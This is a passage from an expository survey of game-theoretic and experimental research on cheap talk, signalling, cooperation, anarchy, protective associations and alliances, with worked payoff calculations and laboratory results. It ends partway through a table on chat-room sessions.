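Handshakers do better than impostors when *h* is more than 7*i*, that is, when more than seven-eighths of those who send the signal are genuine. This is the same threshold a hunter needed before going after the stag. In an established population of handshakers, a rare impostor gets 8 from nearly every partner while the handshakers get 9, so the impostor dies out.

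Biologists call a rule evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot spread against it. Under Skyrms's test in *Signals*, the rule must do better against itself than the mutant does against it. If the two do equally well, the rule must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Hare hunting passes this test when nobody can signal, but fails once there is an unused signal. A handshaker who meets a hare hunter gets 7, the same as hare hunters get with each other. A handshaker who meets another handshaker gets 9, while a hare hunter would get only 7.

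Robson thought the handshake made eventual cooperation look inevitable if the players repeated the prisoner's dilemma, since cooperators can then punish an impostor in later rounds. Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, reached a weaker conclusion for handshakes that may reduce the sender's payoff. They found that cooperation occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

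Even in the one-shot game, cooperators can start again with a new signal after impostors have ruined the old one. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, found that having more signals available favours cooperation, probably because impostors then take longer to hit on the one cooperators are currently using. But Blume (1996), in *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games*, found that when only one player can speak, talk becomes less effective as the number of messages grows and as the game becomes riskier. In that model, members of a population sometimes switch to a best reply to a sample of what others are doing.

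### Signals that help and then lose their meaning

Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, started a whole population with a random mixture of rules instead of introducing a single mutant. Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors* gives the payoffs and results for one of Skyrms's stag hunts. Two stag hunters get 15 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 8 beside a stag hunter and 7 otherwise, so, as in Aumann's example, hare hunters want their partners to hunt stag. Without signals, stag hunting takes over if the initial share of stag hunters, *p*, is above one half, because their average payoff, 15*p*, then exceeds the hare hunters' average of 7 + *p*.

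Skyrms then gave each player two signals with no prior meaning. Each player followed one of eight rules, which specified which signal to send and what to hunt on receiving each one. Of 10,000 random starting mixtures of these rules, 75 per cent ended with everyone hunting stag and 13 per cent with everyone hunting hares.

The other 11 per cent ended in a state that had not existed without signals. Half the population sends one signal and half sends the other, and each player hunts stag only with partners who send the opposite signal. The average payoff is 11, since half of a player's encounters yield 15 and half yield 7. If one signal becomes slightly more common, its senders meet each other more often and do worse, which restores the balance. In this state each player can predict from the signals exactly what the partner will do.

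Once everyone hunts stag, the signals carry no information, since every partner behaves the same way whatever it sends. But they did carry information while the population was evolving toward that state. Suppose that stag hunters in the starting mixture happen to send the first signal more often than the second. Rules that hunt stag only on receiving the first signal then do well and multiply, which makes stag hunting even more common. In this model, Aumann was right that the signal ends up uninformative, but many populations would have ended up hunting hares without it.

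Zollman placed 10,000 players who could send signals on a square grid whose edges joined up. Each played with its eight neighbours and copied the most successful neighbour after every round. On average, more than 99.9 per cent of players ended up hunting stag. Signals added little here, because Skyrms had found that stag hunting took over from 99 per cent of random starts on such a grid even without them. They made more difference when everyone began by hunting hare. For stag hunting to spread without signals, at least six neighbouring players had to switch to stag at the same time, whereas with signals two neighbours could switch one after the other, because the first lost nothing by waiting for the second.

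The pair could then spread easily as long as nobody else sent their signal. If they met hare hunters who already sent it, they would hunt stag with them too and get nothing. With the payoffs of 9, 8 and 7, a three-by-three block of handshakers would stop growing at that point, unless players could see and copy others beyond their immediate neighbours.

Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues extended the idea to larger groups in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (2015). In their model, signals promoted collective action most when the group most needed to coordinate.

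### Learning a code by trial and error

A handshake conveys only one message. To transmit information about the world, agents need a code, such as the lantern signals in Lewis's example. Lewis's players found their code by reasoning about precedents, whereas the learners in Skyrms's *Signals* (2008) only repeat what has worked.

Imagine the sexton keeps an urn for each route the troops might take, each holding one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each number of lanterns, each holding one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". The sexton draws from the urn for the route he sees, and Revere draws from the urn for the lanterns he sees. Each then puts his ball back and, if the warning was right, adds another like it.

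At first the sexton and Revere succeed half the time. Suppose the troops come by land, the sexton happens to show one lantern and Revere happens to warn of a land attack. The next time the troops come by land, the sexton shows one lantern with probability 2/3, and Revere then gives the right warning with probability 2/3. Otherwise the sexton shows two lanterns and Revere is right half the time. Their chance of success for a land attack has risen to 4/9 + 1/6, or about 61 per cent. For an attack by sea it has fallen to about 42 per cent, because Revere is now more likely to warn of a land attack when he sees one lantern and still guesses at random when he sees two. Their chance of success for a sea attack improves once they have had a success with two lanterns.

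Skyrms reports a proof that when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, learners of this kind reach a signalling system with probability one. Which of the two possible systems they reach is a matter of chance. The learners need no prior language or common precedent, and they don't need to know that they are playing a game. Researchers have since trained neural networks to develop codes in more complicated games of the same type.

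The guarantee can fail when the states are not equally likely, which Skyrms calls "bad news" for the evolution of signals. If the troops came by sea 90 per cent of the time, Revere could ignore the tower, always warn of a sea attack, and be right just as often. The sexton would then have no reason to show different lanterns. Some evolving populations settle into this kind of babbling.

Agents can also get stuck in partial communication when there are more than two states. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three signals, A, B and C. The sender uses A for both of the first two states, and either B or C for the third. The receiver guesses between the first two states on seeing A. They succeed two-thirds of the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, showed that random drift can break up such partial communication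 in an evolving population. The sender might drift into using only B for the third state, since C does no better. The receiver's response to C then makes no difference, so it too can drift, perhaps towards the action for the second state. A sender who tried C in the second state would now succeed. Only perfect communication is stable under both selection and drift.

Agents can also learn to signal when the number of signals doesn't match the number of states. In Skyrms's simulations, learners with three signals for two states always learned to communicate efficiently, and often kept two of the signals as synonyms. Learners with two signals for three states always reached the highest possible success rate, two-thirds.

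Learning from neighbours can produce more than one language. Zollman ran Lewis's game on his grid from 10,000 random starts, and every run ended with everyone using one of the two signalling systems. Both systems almost always survived, each in its own regions. Neighbours within a region understood each other perfectly, but someone who did not know which region a signal came from would have learned almost nothing from it.

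### Codes built in the laboratory

People can develop a code quickly when they have a reason to. Zollman describes an experiment, published in 1998, in which Andreas Blume and colleagues gave small groups of players signals with no prior meaning. The players settled on one signalling system in fewer than 20 plays.

The economists Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien set a harder task in 2007. Pairs of players had to refer to geometrical figures that differed in up to three features, using a few letters that each cost money to send. With too few letters, they often failed. When the set of figures stayed the same, arbitrary codes with a short name for each figure often did well. When new figures kept appearing, codes with a separate symbol for each feature had an advantage, because a partner could work out the name of a figure that neither had seen before.

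Selten and Warglien's players, like Lewis's, had a common interest in being understood. Players in both experiments already spoke a language and could follow instructions. Their success shows that cooperating agents can start without a shared code for the task. However, learners as simple as those with the urns provide better evidence about agents that have no language.

### Whether language or cooperation came first

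In 2003, Natalia Komarova and Martin Nowak summed up the evolutionary puzzle as "we speak because we cooperate, we cooperate because we speak". Jeffreys (2007) tried to break this circle in *How can “cheap talk” yield coordination, given a conflict?*, focusing on cooperation among people who are not relatives and so have no common interest from shared genes.

1. A costly signal vouches for its own message, because its strength reflects what the sender can afford.
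2. Language combines separate units, like a code of ones and zeros, so a false sentence costs no more to produce than a true one. Dropping the word "no" can make a sentence both false and shorter.
3. Words alone therefore could not have led unrelated people to trust each other.
4. Such people must already have been able to cooperate, with the help of costly signals and reputation, before language could evolve among them.

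The third step is open to doubt. Lachmann and colleagues showed that signals that take little effort to produce can stay honest if listeners punish lies, although punishing a liar for the benefit of others is itself a kind of cooperation, which would fit Jeffreys's view. A more basic difficulty is that, in the models above, handshakers in the stag hunt and the learners with urns acquire signals without being willing to make any sacrifice. At least simple codes could therefore have come before the kind of cooperation Jeffreys had in mind, and each could then have helped the other develop.

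Jeffreys also designed a game, ChickenHawk, to separate the willingness to cooperate from the ability to coordinate. Two players each demand or cede a single entry in a $100 prize draw. If one demands and the other cedes, the player who demands gets the entry. If both demand or both cede, neither gets anything. Ceding out of generosity therefore helps the partner only if the partner demands.

Groups of players stood in a circle and chose by putting a red or blue ticket into a box, under one of four conditions:

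- **No signals:** they faced outward, did not know who their partners were and voted secretly.
- **Reputation:** they faced each other and voted openly, and learned afterwards who their partners had been.
- **Tickets:** they knew their partners and could raise or wave their tickets but not speak, and each was bound by the ticket held up at the end.
- **Talk:** they knew their partners, talked for 30 seconds and then voted secretly.

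Jeffreys ran the game on a college campus in Utah, where more than 80 per cent of players were active Mormons, and then at a shopping mall in Salt Lake City with a more varied crowd. The table shows how many pairs won an entry and how many individuals ceded.

| Condition | Campus: pairs that won | Campus: players who ceded | Mall: pairs that won | Mall: players who ceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 33% | 21% | 21% | 11% |
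| Reputation | 46% | 69% | 50% | 46% |
| Tickets | 42% | 69% | 50% | 46% |
| Talk | 92% | 50% | 64% | 32% |

On campus, players who could only wave tickets were generous but did no better than chance. If 69 per cent of players cede independently, 43 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.69 × 0.31) will include one player who cedes and one who doesn't. Jeffreys had expected this condition to work best. In an earlier paper, *Natural-Language “Cheap Talk” Enables Coordination on a Social-Dilemma Game*, he suggested that people might be so eager to display their self-sacrifice that they got in each other's way. That points to a flaw in the comparison, because the players with tickets chose in public and those who talked chose in secret. Some of the improvement among those who talked may have come from the secrecy.

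The talkers' honesty is also less remarkable than it looks, because a player who agrees to cede and then demands gets nothing unless the partner also breaks the agreement by ceding. The agreement is thus a fragile equilibrium, and talk mainly helped the pair choose which of them would win. Before they have chosen, both gain from having some way to decide, since a coin toss would give each an even chance of an entry, while without one each has a good chance of getting nothing.

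At the mall, 9 of the 14 pairs who talked won an entry, too few to rule out chance. The figures imply that one player ceded and the other demanded in each of those nine pairs, and that both demanded in the other five. Talking seems to have stopped partners from both ceding, but it did not always settle which of them should. Jeffreys thinks some players probably made false promises. He proposes that accent and slang, which take years to acquire, are costly signals of membership that lend credibility to cheap talk among people who share them. The drop from campus to mall fits this, but the two groups also differed in religion, age and how well they knew each other.

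None of this can settle which capacity evolved first, since all the players had grown up with both.

### Cheap talk on networks

Recent simulations have returned to the prisoner's dilemma, where impostors destroy Robson's handshake. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, found that cheap talk did little to sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone. Cooperation survived there mainly when agents were only slightly more likely to copy successful rules than unsuccessful ones. Talk did sustain cooperation on a grid, where cooperators can cluster and deal mostly with each other. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) allowed a wider range of rules. Defectors still dominated well-mixed populations, but some conditional cooperators survived if responding to signals did not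 reduce their payoffs.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, added randomness to how agents adopt rules. In each simulation, 2,500 agents first chose whether to send a signal, then whether to help their partner at a cost to themselves. Each agent's rule specified whether to signal and how to treat partners who did or did not signal. Every rule carried a reasoning cost except always cooperating or always defecting with a matching signal. Agents usually copied more successful neighbours but occasionally adopted a rule at random, which Song and colleagues call exploration. Messages always arrived intact.

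On grids and similar networks, where agents had about four neighbours each, average cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. The population then went through a cycle:

1. Conditional cooperators, who are Robson's handshakers, invade a population of silent defectors.
2. Unconditional cooperators spread behind them, because they save the reasoning cost.
3. Agents who stay silent, defect against anyone who signals and cooperate with anyone who does not move in and exploit them.
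4. Silent defectors exploit these agents in turn, and the cycle starts again.

Within a cluster, the conditional cooperators form an outer shell that faces the defectors, and the others live inside it. The population stays stuck in defection for long periods if there is much less exploration, while much more exploration brings in random newcomers that break up the clusters before they can grow.

This benefit disappears under several conditions. In a well-mixed population, cooperation fails completely without exploration, and adding exploration hardly raises it. In scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many partners, cooperation is nearly perfect without exploration and declines as exploration increases, probably because random changes disrupt the best-connected cooperators. A high reasoning cost eliminates every rule that responds to signals, leaving an ordinary prisoner's dilemma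 in which exploration cannot restore cooperation. A strong temptation to defect also prevents lasting clusters.

Song and colleagues measure that temptation as the ratio of the helper's loss to the net gain from mutual help. The ratio is 0.02 in the runs they follow in most detail, so the recipient gains 51 times what the helper loses. Their averages cover ratios up to 0.3, at which the recipient still gains more than four times what the helper loses. In the prisoner's dilemma used for Robson's handshake, a player loses 1 or 2 points by cooperating, depending on what the partner does, and each player gets 2 points more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The comparable ratio is therefore between 0.5 and 1, a stronger temptation than any in those averages.

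## Models of anarchy and mutual defence, 1974–2008

The agents in these simulations could refuse to help a neighbour, but they could not rob a neighbour or defend one against robbers. Since the 1970s, philosophers and economists have modelled agents who can rob and defend each other, and asked when such agents would keep the peace or band together.

### Nozick's protective associations

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether something like a state could arise without anyone planning it. He begins with John Locke's state of nature, which is less bleak than Hobbes's. In it, a natural law forbids people to harm each other, and anyone may punish those who do. But people who judge their own cases overestimate the harm they have suffered and take too much revenge, which starts feuds.

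Nozick doubts that talking can end a feud. If one side says it will stop retaliating, the other is safe only if the first no longer feels entitled to revenge. Nothing one person could do to bind himself would give the other side enough assurance, and tacit agreements to stop would also be unstable.

Some people are too weak to enforce their rights alone. Nozick imagines them forming mutual-protection associations, in which everyone answers any member's call for defence. This requires at least one shared signal, the call itself, which members can misuse. A paranoid member might summon the others constantly, and a dishonest one might claim to be defending himself when he wanted help to rob an outsider. Two members who quarrelled might each call for help against the other.

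If an association stayed out of quarrels between its members, they might split into factions and fight. Aggressors would also join as many associations as they could to escape retaliation. Nozick therefore expects lasting associations to have some procedure for finding out who is right. Such a procedure would deal with false complaints about past wrongs, but a member under attack cannot wait for an inquiry. He also expects members who are tired of being on call to pay specialists, which would turn the associations into businesses.

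When the clients of two such agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right, he sees three possibilities:

1. One agency always wins the resulting fights, and the loser's clients move to it.
2. Each agency wins near its own headquarters, and clients move house or change agency until each has its own territory.
3. The agencies are evenly matched and agree to accept the rulings of a third judge, because constant fighting would cost them too much.

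In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement. The value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A client of the second-strongest agency is badly protected whenever he quarrels with a client of the strongest, so customers leave the weaker agencies, which weakens them further.

Others disagreed about this outcome, as Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) recount in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*. David Friedman argued that many agencies could survive, since war is expensive and they could avoid it by contract. Tyler Cowen replied that the advantages of a large network would lead to monopoly. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham answered that agencies would find it hard to collude, because each could gain by abandoning the agreement and offering better terms. Friedman's peace, like Nozick's third possibility, requires the agencies to negotiate,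 while the first two possibilities don't require them to communicate at all.

Nozick compares his account with the origin of money. Traders accept goods they expect others to want, and gradually come to use the same ones without agreeing to do so. The state he describes likewise needs no founding contract, so his account avoids Lloyd's objection that people without common meanings could not draw one up. But clients and agencies still make many smaller agreements, and Nozick assumes that they can state the terms.

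### The economic model of anarchy

Economists dropped the assumption that most people respect each other's rights. In the models that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) survey in *Economics of Conflict*, agents arm whenever doing so benefits them.

Suppose two agents have 100 units of resources each and can turn each unit into either food or arms. They choose their arms at the same time, then divide all the food in proportion to arms. If one agent has *g* units of arms and the other has *h*, the first gets

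(200 − *g* − *h*) × *g*/(*g* + *h*) = 200*g*/(*g* + *h*) − *g*

A small increase in *g* changes this by 200*h*/(*g* + *h*)² − 1 per unit, so the agent keeps arming until (*g* + *h*)² = 200*h*. For the other agent the condition is (*g* + *h*)² = 200*g*, so *g* and *h* are equal. Then 4*g*² = 200*g*, and *g* is 50. Each agent turns half its resources into arms and ends with 50 units of food. Had neither armed and had they shared the food equally, each would have had 100.

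Suppose the two agents promise each other to keep only 2 units of arms each. If both keep the promise, each gets 98 units of food. But an agent who believes the other's promise does best with 18 units of arms, since (18 + 2)² = 200 × 2. It then takes nine-tenths of the remaining 180 units of food, or 162, and leaves the other with 18. Like "I will cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma, the promise is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. And since the game has only one equilibrium, the agents cannot use talk to reach a better one.

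Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that agents under anarchy cannot write enforceable contracts to disarm, because enforcement itself rests on the threat of force. Repeated interaction can help sustain an agreement to disarm completely. An agent who breaks it gains almost 100 at once, but if both then arm with 50 for ever, it loses 50 in every later round. It therefore keeps the agreement if it values the next round at least 2/3 as much as the current one. However, Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that fighting can change the rivals' strength for years, so an agent that cares about the future may attack now to be rid of its rival, the opposite of what Axelrod's calculations suggest.

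### When arming does not pay

In *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) found that agents who meet only once need not end up in conflict. Whether they do depends on how well weapons work. In the example above, a single unit of arms takes everything from an unarmed opponent. Economists also use a formula in which an agent's share depends on the difference between the two stocks of arms:

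share = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*g* − *h*)))

The larger *k* is, the more effective arms are. If *k* is 0.01, an agent with 50 units of arms facing an unarmed one takes 62 per cent of 150 units of food, or about 93, when it would have got 100 by staying unarmed. At this value of *k*, neither agent gains by arming, whatever the other does, so both can live in peace without exchanging a message. If *k* is 0.02, each agent again acquires 50 units of arms.

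Peace of this kind need not be fair, since Skaperdas also found that agents can cooperate while one dominates the other. Producing more does not bring power either. Under the first formula, if one agent gets two units of food from each unit of resources and the other gets one, the more productive agent gives up more food for each unit of arms. It therefore arms with only 44 units against the other's 62 and receives 41 per cent of the food.

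Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when armed rivals could coexist without a ruler. His examples included the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals. He found that anarchy lasts only if additional fighting effort brings sharply diminishing returns and everyone has enough to live on. If shares in the first example depended on the squares of the two stocks of arms, each agent would put about 67 units into arms and end with 33 units of food. Agents who needed 40 units of food to survive could not live that way for long. A standoff needs no language, as elephant seals show, but rivals who merely balance each other's force are not cooperating in the sense used here.

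### Settling without a fight

Fighting destroys things, so armed rivals often do better to divide the food peacefully. They still arm, because arms improve their bargaining position. Skaperdas (2006) showed that how much they arm depends on the rule they use to divide the food.

Suppose the two agents divide half the food equally and the other half in proportion to arms. An extra unit of arms now brings less food, so each agent arms with about 33 units and gets 67 units of food. An agent could reject the rule and fight for everything, but even if it chose its arms for that fight, it would gain only if fighting destroyed less than about 5 per cent of the food. Under a rule of equal shares regardless of arms, both could disarm and get 100, but a single armed agent could then take everything, so the rule survives only if a fight would destroy at least half the food.

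This setting, unlike the first example, can have several equilibria, and talk can help agents settle on one that wastes less. Agents can also use talk against each other. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) applies the same formulas to lawsuits and lobbying, in which each side spends money on arguments to defeat the other's.

### Pooled defence

Smith and colleagues set up a laboratory version of Nozick's associations in which an attack with *o* units of offence against *d* units of defence succeeds with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*). Ten attacking units beat ten defending units half the time. If three members with ten units each pool their defence, all 30 units protect whichever of them is attacked, and a ten-unit attack succeeds only a quarter of the time (10/40). Attackers can restore the original odds by pooling 30 units of their own.

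Pooling also weakens each member's reason to contribute. A person defending himself alone would be certain to lose if he gave up his ten units. If a member of the group gave up his, the chance of a successful attack would rise only from a quarter to a third, and he could put the ten units to productive use.

In the experiment, a computer pools the defence automatically, but in a village somebody has to raise the alarm, and the others have to understand it and come. Otherwise the victim has only ten units and an even chance.

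Defence is also hard to keep up once it has worked. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes a model in which people choose between farming and stealing, and farmers spend part of their time on guard. When stealing and guarding are equally effective, half the population steals and farmers spend half their time on guard. Everyone gets a quarter of what they would have if nobody stole or stood guard. If all farmers spent slightly more than half their time on guard, people would do better by farming than by stealing, so everyone would farm and get almost half instead of a quarter. But once nobody was stealing, each farmer would do better to stop guarding, and theft would return. Someone therefore has to enforce a promise to stay on guard, and in this model a government does so.

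### When two join against a third

Allies who fight for a prize also face the problem of dividing it afterwards. Suppose three equally strong players fight over a prize worth 90. Each wins a third of the time and expects 30. If two of them ally, they win two-thirds of the time but then have to fight each other, so each still expects 30. Bloch (2010) reports in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* that economists call this the paradox of alliance formation.

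*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) proves that two of three players will ally only if allying makes them stronger than the sum of their separate strengths. For example, if the chance of winning depends on the square of a side's arms and all three players have ten units, two allies beat the third four times in five, and each ally has an expected payoff of 36. Such alliances tend to form among weaker players against the strongest. In a similar model that Bloch describes, players with strengths of 6, 5 and 2 win 42, 50 and 8 per cent of the time, so the strongest player is not the most likely to win.

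Suk Jae Noh added the problems of dividing the prize and getting allies to contribute. According to Smith and colleagues, alliances remain possible in his 2002 model for certain levels of internal costs and returns to pooling. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics concluded more pessimistically in 2003 that two of three players will never ally.

The models disagree mainly because Skaperdas fixes each player's strength in advance, while Esteban and Sákovics let the players choose how hard to fight. In their model, each unit of effort costs more than the last. The table instead uses a constant cost of 1 per unit, which simplifies the arithmetic and leads to the same difficulty. It gives average results for a prize of 90, minus the cost of effort, if each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

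| Arrangement | Allies win | Each ally ends with | Third player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | – | 10 | 10 |
| Allies fight each other for the prize afterwards | 1/5 of the time | 2.7 | 57.6 |
| Allies split the prize; each chooses its own effort | 1/3 of the time | 10 | 40 |
| Allies split the prize and enforce a joint effort | 1/2 of the time | 11.25 | 22.5 |

Allies who expect to fight each other afterwards have little to gain from winning together, and each hopes the other will make the effort. They gain from the alliance only if they can agree in advance how to divide the winnings and can hold each other to an agreed effort. A promise to fight hard is not enough, because each ally would do better to slack while the other kept its word.

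Garfinkel (2004) argued that slacking by allies can be a reason to form alliances, since it reduces wasted effort. Four players who fight alone over a prize of 160 each expect a net gain of 10. If they form two rival pairs, each expects 15, even though the winning pair will then fight over the prize. Limited resources can also make an alliance worthwhile. Bloch describes a 2008 model by Dan Kovenock and Kai Konrad in which the side that spends more always wins, and two poor players can gain by joining against a rich one.

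The best arrangement for all three players in the table is to share the prize without fighting and take 30 each. But a player who leaves gets 40 if the other two stay together, and only 10 if they split up and everyone fights alone. Whether peace lasts therefore depends on what a player tempted to leave expects the others to do. The other two can credibly threaten to split up, because each of them would get 10 either way.

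In the models of coalition formation that Bloch discusses, players announce which group they want to join, and everyone understands the announcements. In one version, a group forms only if all its members name it. The modellers thus assume agents can make agreements, and mainly study which ones would last. In most of the models, players also know each other's strength. Konrad and Morath (2018) dropped that assumption and found that offering or refusing an alliance can reveal how strong a player is, which gives players a reason to bluff.

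Real alliances last partly because of their written terms. Bloch cites an early study which found that only 27 per cent of allies honoured their commitments. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues later read the treaties' exact terms, which often require help only in particular circumstances, and put the figure at about 75 per cent. The higher figure suggests that states can often keep specific promises without a world government. It does not show how often the treaties changed what states did, since states may promise only what they would have done anyway.

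### Which game Hobbes described

Cheap talk alone cannot bring peace if Hobbes's state of nature is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it might if the state of nature is a stag hunt. In 1969 the philosopher David Gauthier interpreted the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton published books in 1986 that complicated this reading. Kavka distinguished dominators, who want power for its own sake, from moderates, who want it only for security. Moderates may still attack first because they fear that someone else will. Hampton observed that people who met repeatedly would have reason to keep their agreements, and she blamed much of the conflict on shortsightedness. She compared the choice of a sovereign to the battle of the sexes. Everyone wants some sovereign but people disagree about whom to choose, so talking could help them decide.

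Michael Moehler argued in 2009 that the state of nature is an assurance game, another name for the stag hunt. Hobbes's second law of nature supports this view, since it requires people to give up their right to everything if others do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested person would rather keep that right while the others gave it up.

Peter Vanderschraaf had objected in 2006 that such analyses assume everyone has the same preferences. He simulated mixed populations whose members learned from experience, and found that even a few dominators could draw the moderates into war. Hun Chung argued in 2015 that when people are unsure what kind of person they are facing, universal war can result even if most of them prefer peace.

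The payoffs of the stag hunt used earlier show how this can happen, with "stag" standing for keeping the peace and "hare" for attacking. A moderate keeps the peace only if the other person is at least seven-eighths likely to do so. If more than one stranger in eight is a dominator, every moderate attacks as well. Chung stresses how much people value their own lives, so the payoff for being attacked while keeping the peace could be far below the 0 used here. If it were −92, the threshold would rise to 99 per cent, and slightly more than one dominator in a hundred would be enough to start a war.

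Moderates who knew each other to be moderates could agree on peace by talking. Strangers learn nothing from "I come in peace", because a dominator would say it too. Making a sacrifice to show good faith might not identify the moderates either, because a dominator, who enjoys conquest, might gain more from a trusting victim than a moderate gains from peace, and would then be willing to sacrifice more to be believed.

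## Experiments with people, 1992–2018

In theory, then, strangers in the state of nature learn nothing from each other's assurances. To see what happens in practice, experimenters compare groups that are allowed to talk with groups that are not. They have done this many times with social dilemmas and a few times with games in which players can rob each other, but there is much less evidence on trade.

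### Covenants and swords

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the claim by Hobbes that gave their paper, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, its title. They studied shared resources such as fisheries, grazing land and groundwater, where each user gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly. Others could only pay to fine one another, and others could do both.

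Talk raised the groups' returns even when nobody could punish a broken promise, and repeated talk raised them further. Fines alone worked less well than talk alone, and achieved little once the players had paid for them. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, which supports Hobbes's view that the threat of punishment strengthens agreements.

### How much talk helps

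In 1995 David Sally combined the results of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites Sally's review and a later one for the estimate that meeting and talking raise the cooperation rate by 40 percentage points on average.

The later review, Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. It measured the effect by *d*, the difference in average cooperation between people who could and could not communicate, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). Overall, *d* was 1.01. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than 84 per cent of those who could not. For face-to-face discussion *d* was 1.21, which corresponds to 89 per cent, and for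 written messages it was 0.46, or 68 per cent. Communication also raised cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones, although larger groups have more members who might break an agreement.

Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, conclude from earlier experiments that free written conversation works almost as well as meeting in person, while choosing a message from a menu works much less well. This may be why Charness's players, whose messages were marked slips of paper, cooperated so rarely in the prisoner's dilemma.

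People can also cooperate without talking. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), 20 pairs played 15 rounds of a dilemma with blocks on a table. Some pairs could talk freely, while the others could not communicate and had blinders hiding their faces from each other. In both conditions, most rounds ended in cooperation. The players did not know how many rounds there would be, so the prospect of future rounds could sustain cooperation in the silent pairs, as it did among the programs in Axelrod's tournaments.

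### Promises, identity and recognising cooperators

Talk could increase cooperation because people dislike breaking promises, because it makes them feel closer to each other, or because it helps them judge who will cooperate. He and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these causes. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each got €8 if both cooperated and €4 if both defected, while a lone defector got €12 and the partner nothing. The pairs played under one of four conditions:

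- **Baseline:** the players chose first and then met in silence for ten seconds.
- **Silent:** they met in silence for ten seconds and then chose.
- **Restricted talk:** they talked face to face for two minutes before choosing, but could not say anything that either choice would turn into a lie.
- **Free talk:** they talked for two minutes without restrictions.

In the baseline, 21 per cent of players cooperated. Seeing the partner first made little difference. Cooperation was 43 per cent when talk was restricted and 77 per cent when players could talk freely.

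Restricted talk thus doubled cooperation although nobody could make a promise. He and colleagues attribute this to players recognising what kind of person they had met. Players who could make promises mostly kept them, so a promise also helped the partner predict what the speaker would do. Using the players' predictions about their partners, He and colleagues estimate that recognition accounts for about 41 of the 56 percentage points by which cooperation rose in total, or 74 per cent. Restricted talk had produced about 22 of those 41 points, and the other 19 came from what players learned from their partners' promises. They attribute the remaining 15 points to players' reluctance to break their word.

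Recognition can have this effect because many people want to cooperate if the other person does. Each player also took a separate test of concern for others. Those who scored as selfish cooperated much less than the rest in the baseline condition, but the difference was smaller or absent in the other conditions.

The silent meeting tested whether seeing a partner makes people more considerate, which differs from feeling part of a group. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), a review of research on shared resources, reports that talk works better when people use it to build a common identity. It also reports that effective talk helps people understand their problem, find possible solutions and agree on one.

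### Thieves and farmers without talk

In the experiments covered so far, the worst a player could do was refuse to cooperate or take too much from a common stock. Duffy and Kim let players steal, using their model of farmers and thieves described earlier. In each session, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose 30 times whether to farm or steal, and farmers also chose how much of their time to spend on guard. The instructions used neutral labels for these choices. The students could not communicate.

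Duffy and Kim made stealing much more effective than guarding, so that in equilibrium seven of the ten players steal and the three farmers spend 70 per cent of their time guarding. Two of the three groups moved towards this outcome. In the third, farmers guarded too little and about eight players stole in an average round, and in two rounds everyone stole and nothing was produced.

In three further sessions, an eleventh player acted as ruler, setting the share of time that every farmer had to spend on guard and earning the same as a farmer. The rulers learned to require 80 per cent. In the last ten rounds, fewer than one player in ten stole on average. In the equilibrium with a ruler, everyone earns $1.20 a round, compared with $0.60 for thieves and $0.41 for farmers when there is no ruler. The rulers' only message was the guard time, which worked because the farmers had to obey it.

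All three rulers later tried lowering the requirement to 70 per cent, hoping that everyone would keep farming and earn more. They could not explain the plan to the others, and the attempts had little success. Talking might have helped the rulers or the groups without a ruler, but the experiment did not test this.

### A chat room in a war

Smith and colleagues, who had tested Nozick's protective associations, let their players talk. Each session had six students at George Mason University, who started with between 19 and 29 units of a good, depending on their quiz scores. A unit in production earned its owner money every second, but other players could steal it. Players could convert units into weapons or defences, which took ten seconds. Converted units could not be stolen but earned nothing. Players could see everyone's holdings and every attack. Each session lasted 40 minutes, though the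 players did not know this.

The players could write in a public chat room throughout, as long as they did not reveal their names, offer payments outside the game or make threats. In half the sessions they could also form groups, which pooled their defences and had private chat rooms. Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the average share of all units in production. The table lists the sessions from worst to best.

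| Sessions | Efficiency in each session | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With groups | 13.3%, 17.6%, 22.7%, 26.7%, 34.4%, 51.4% | 27.7% |
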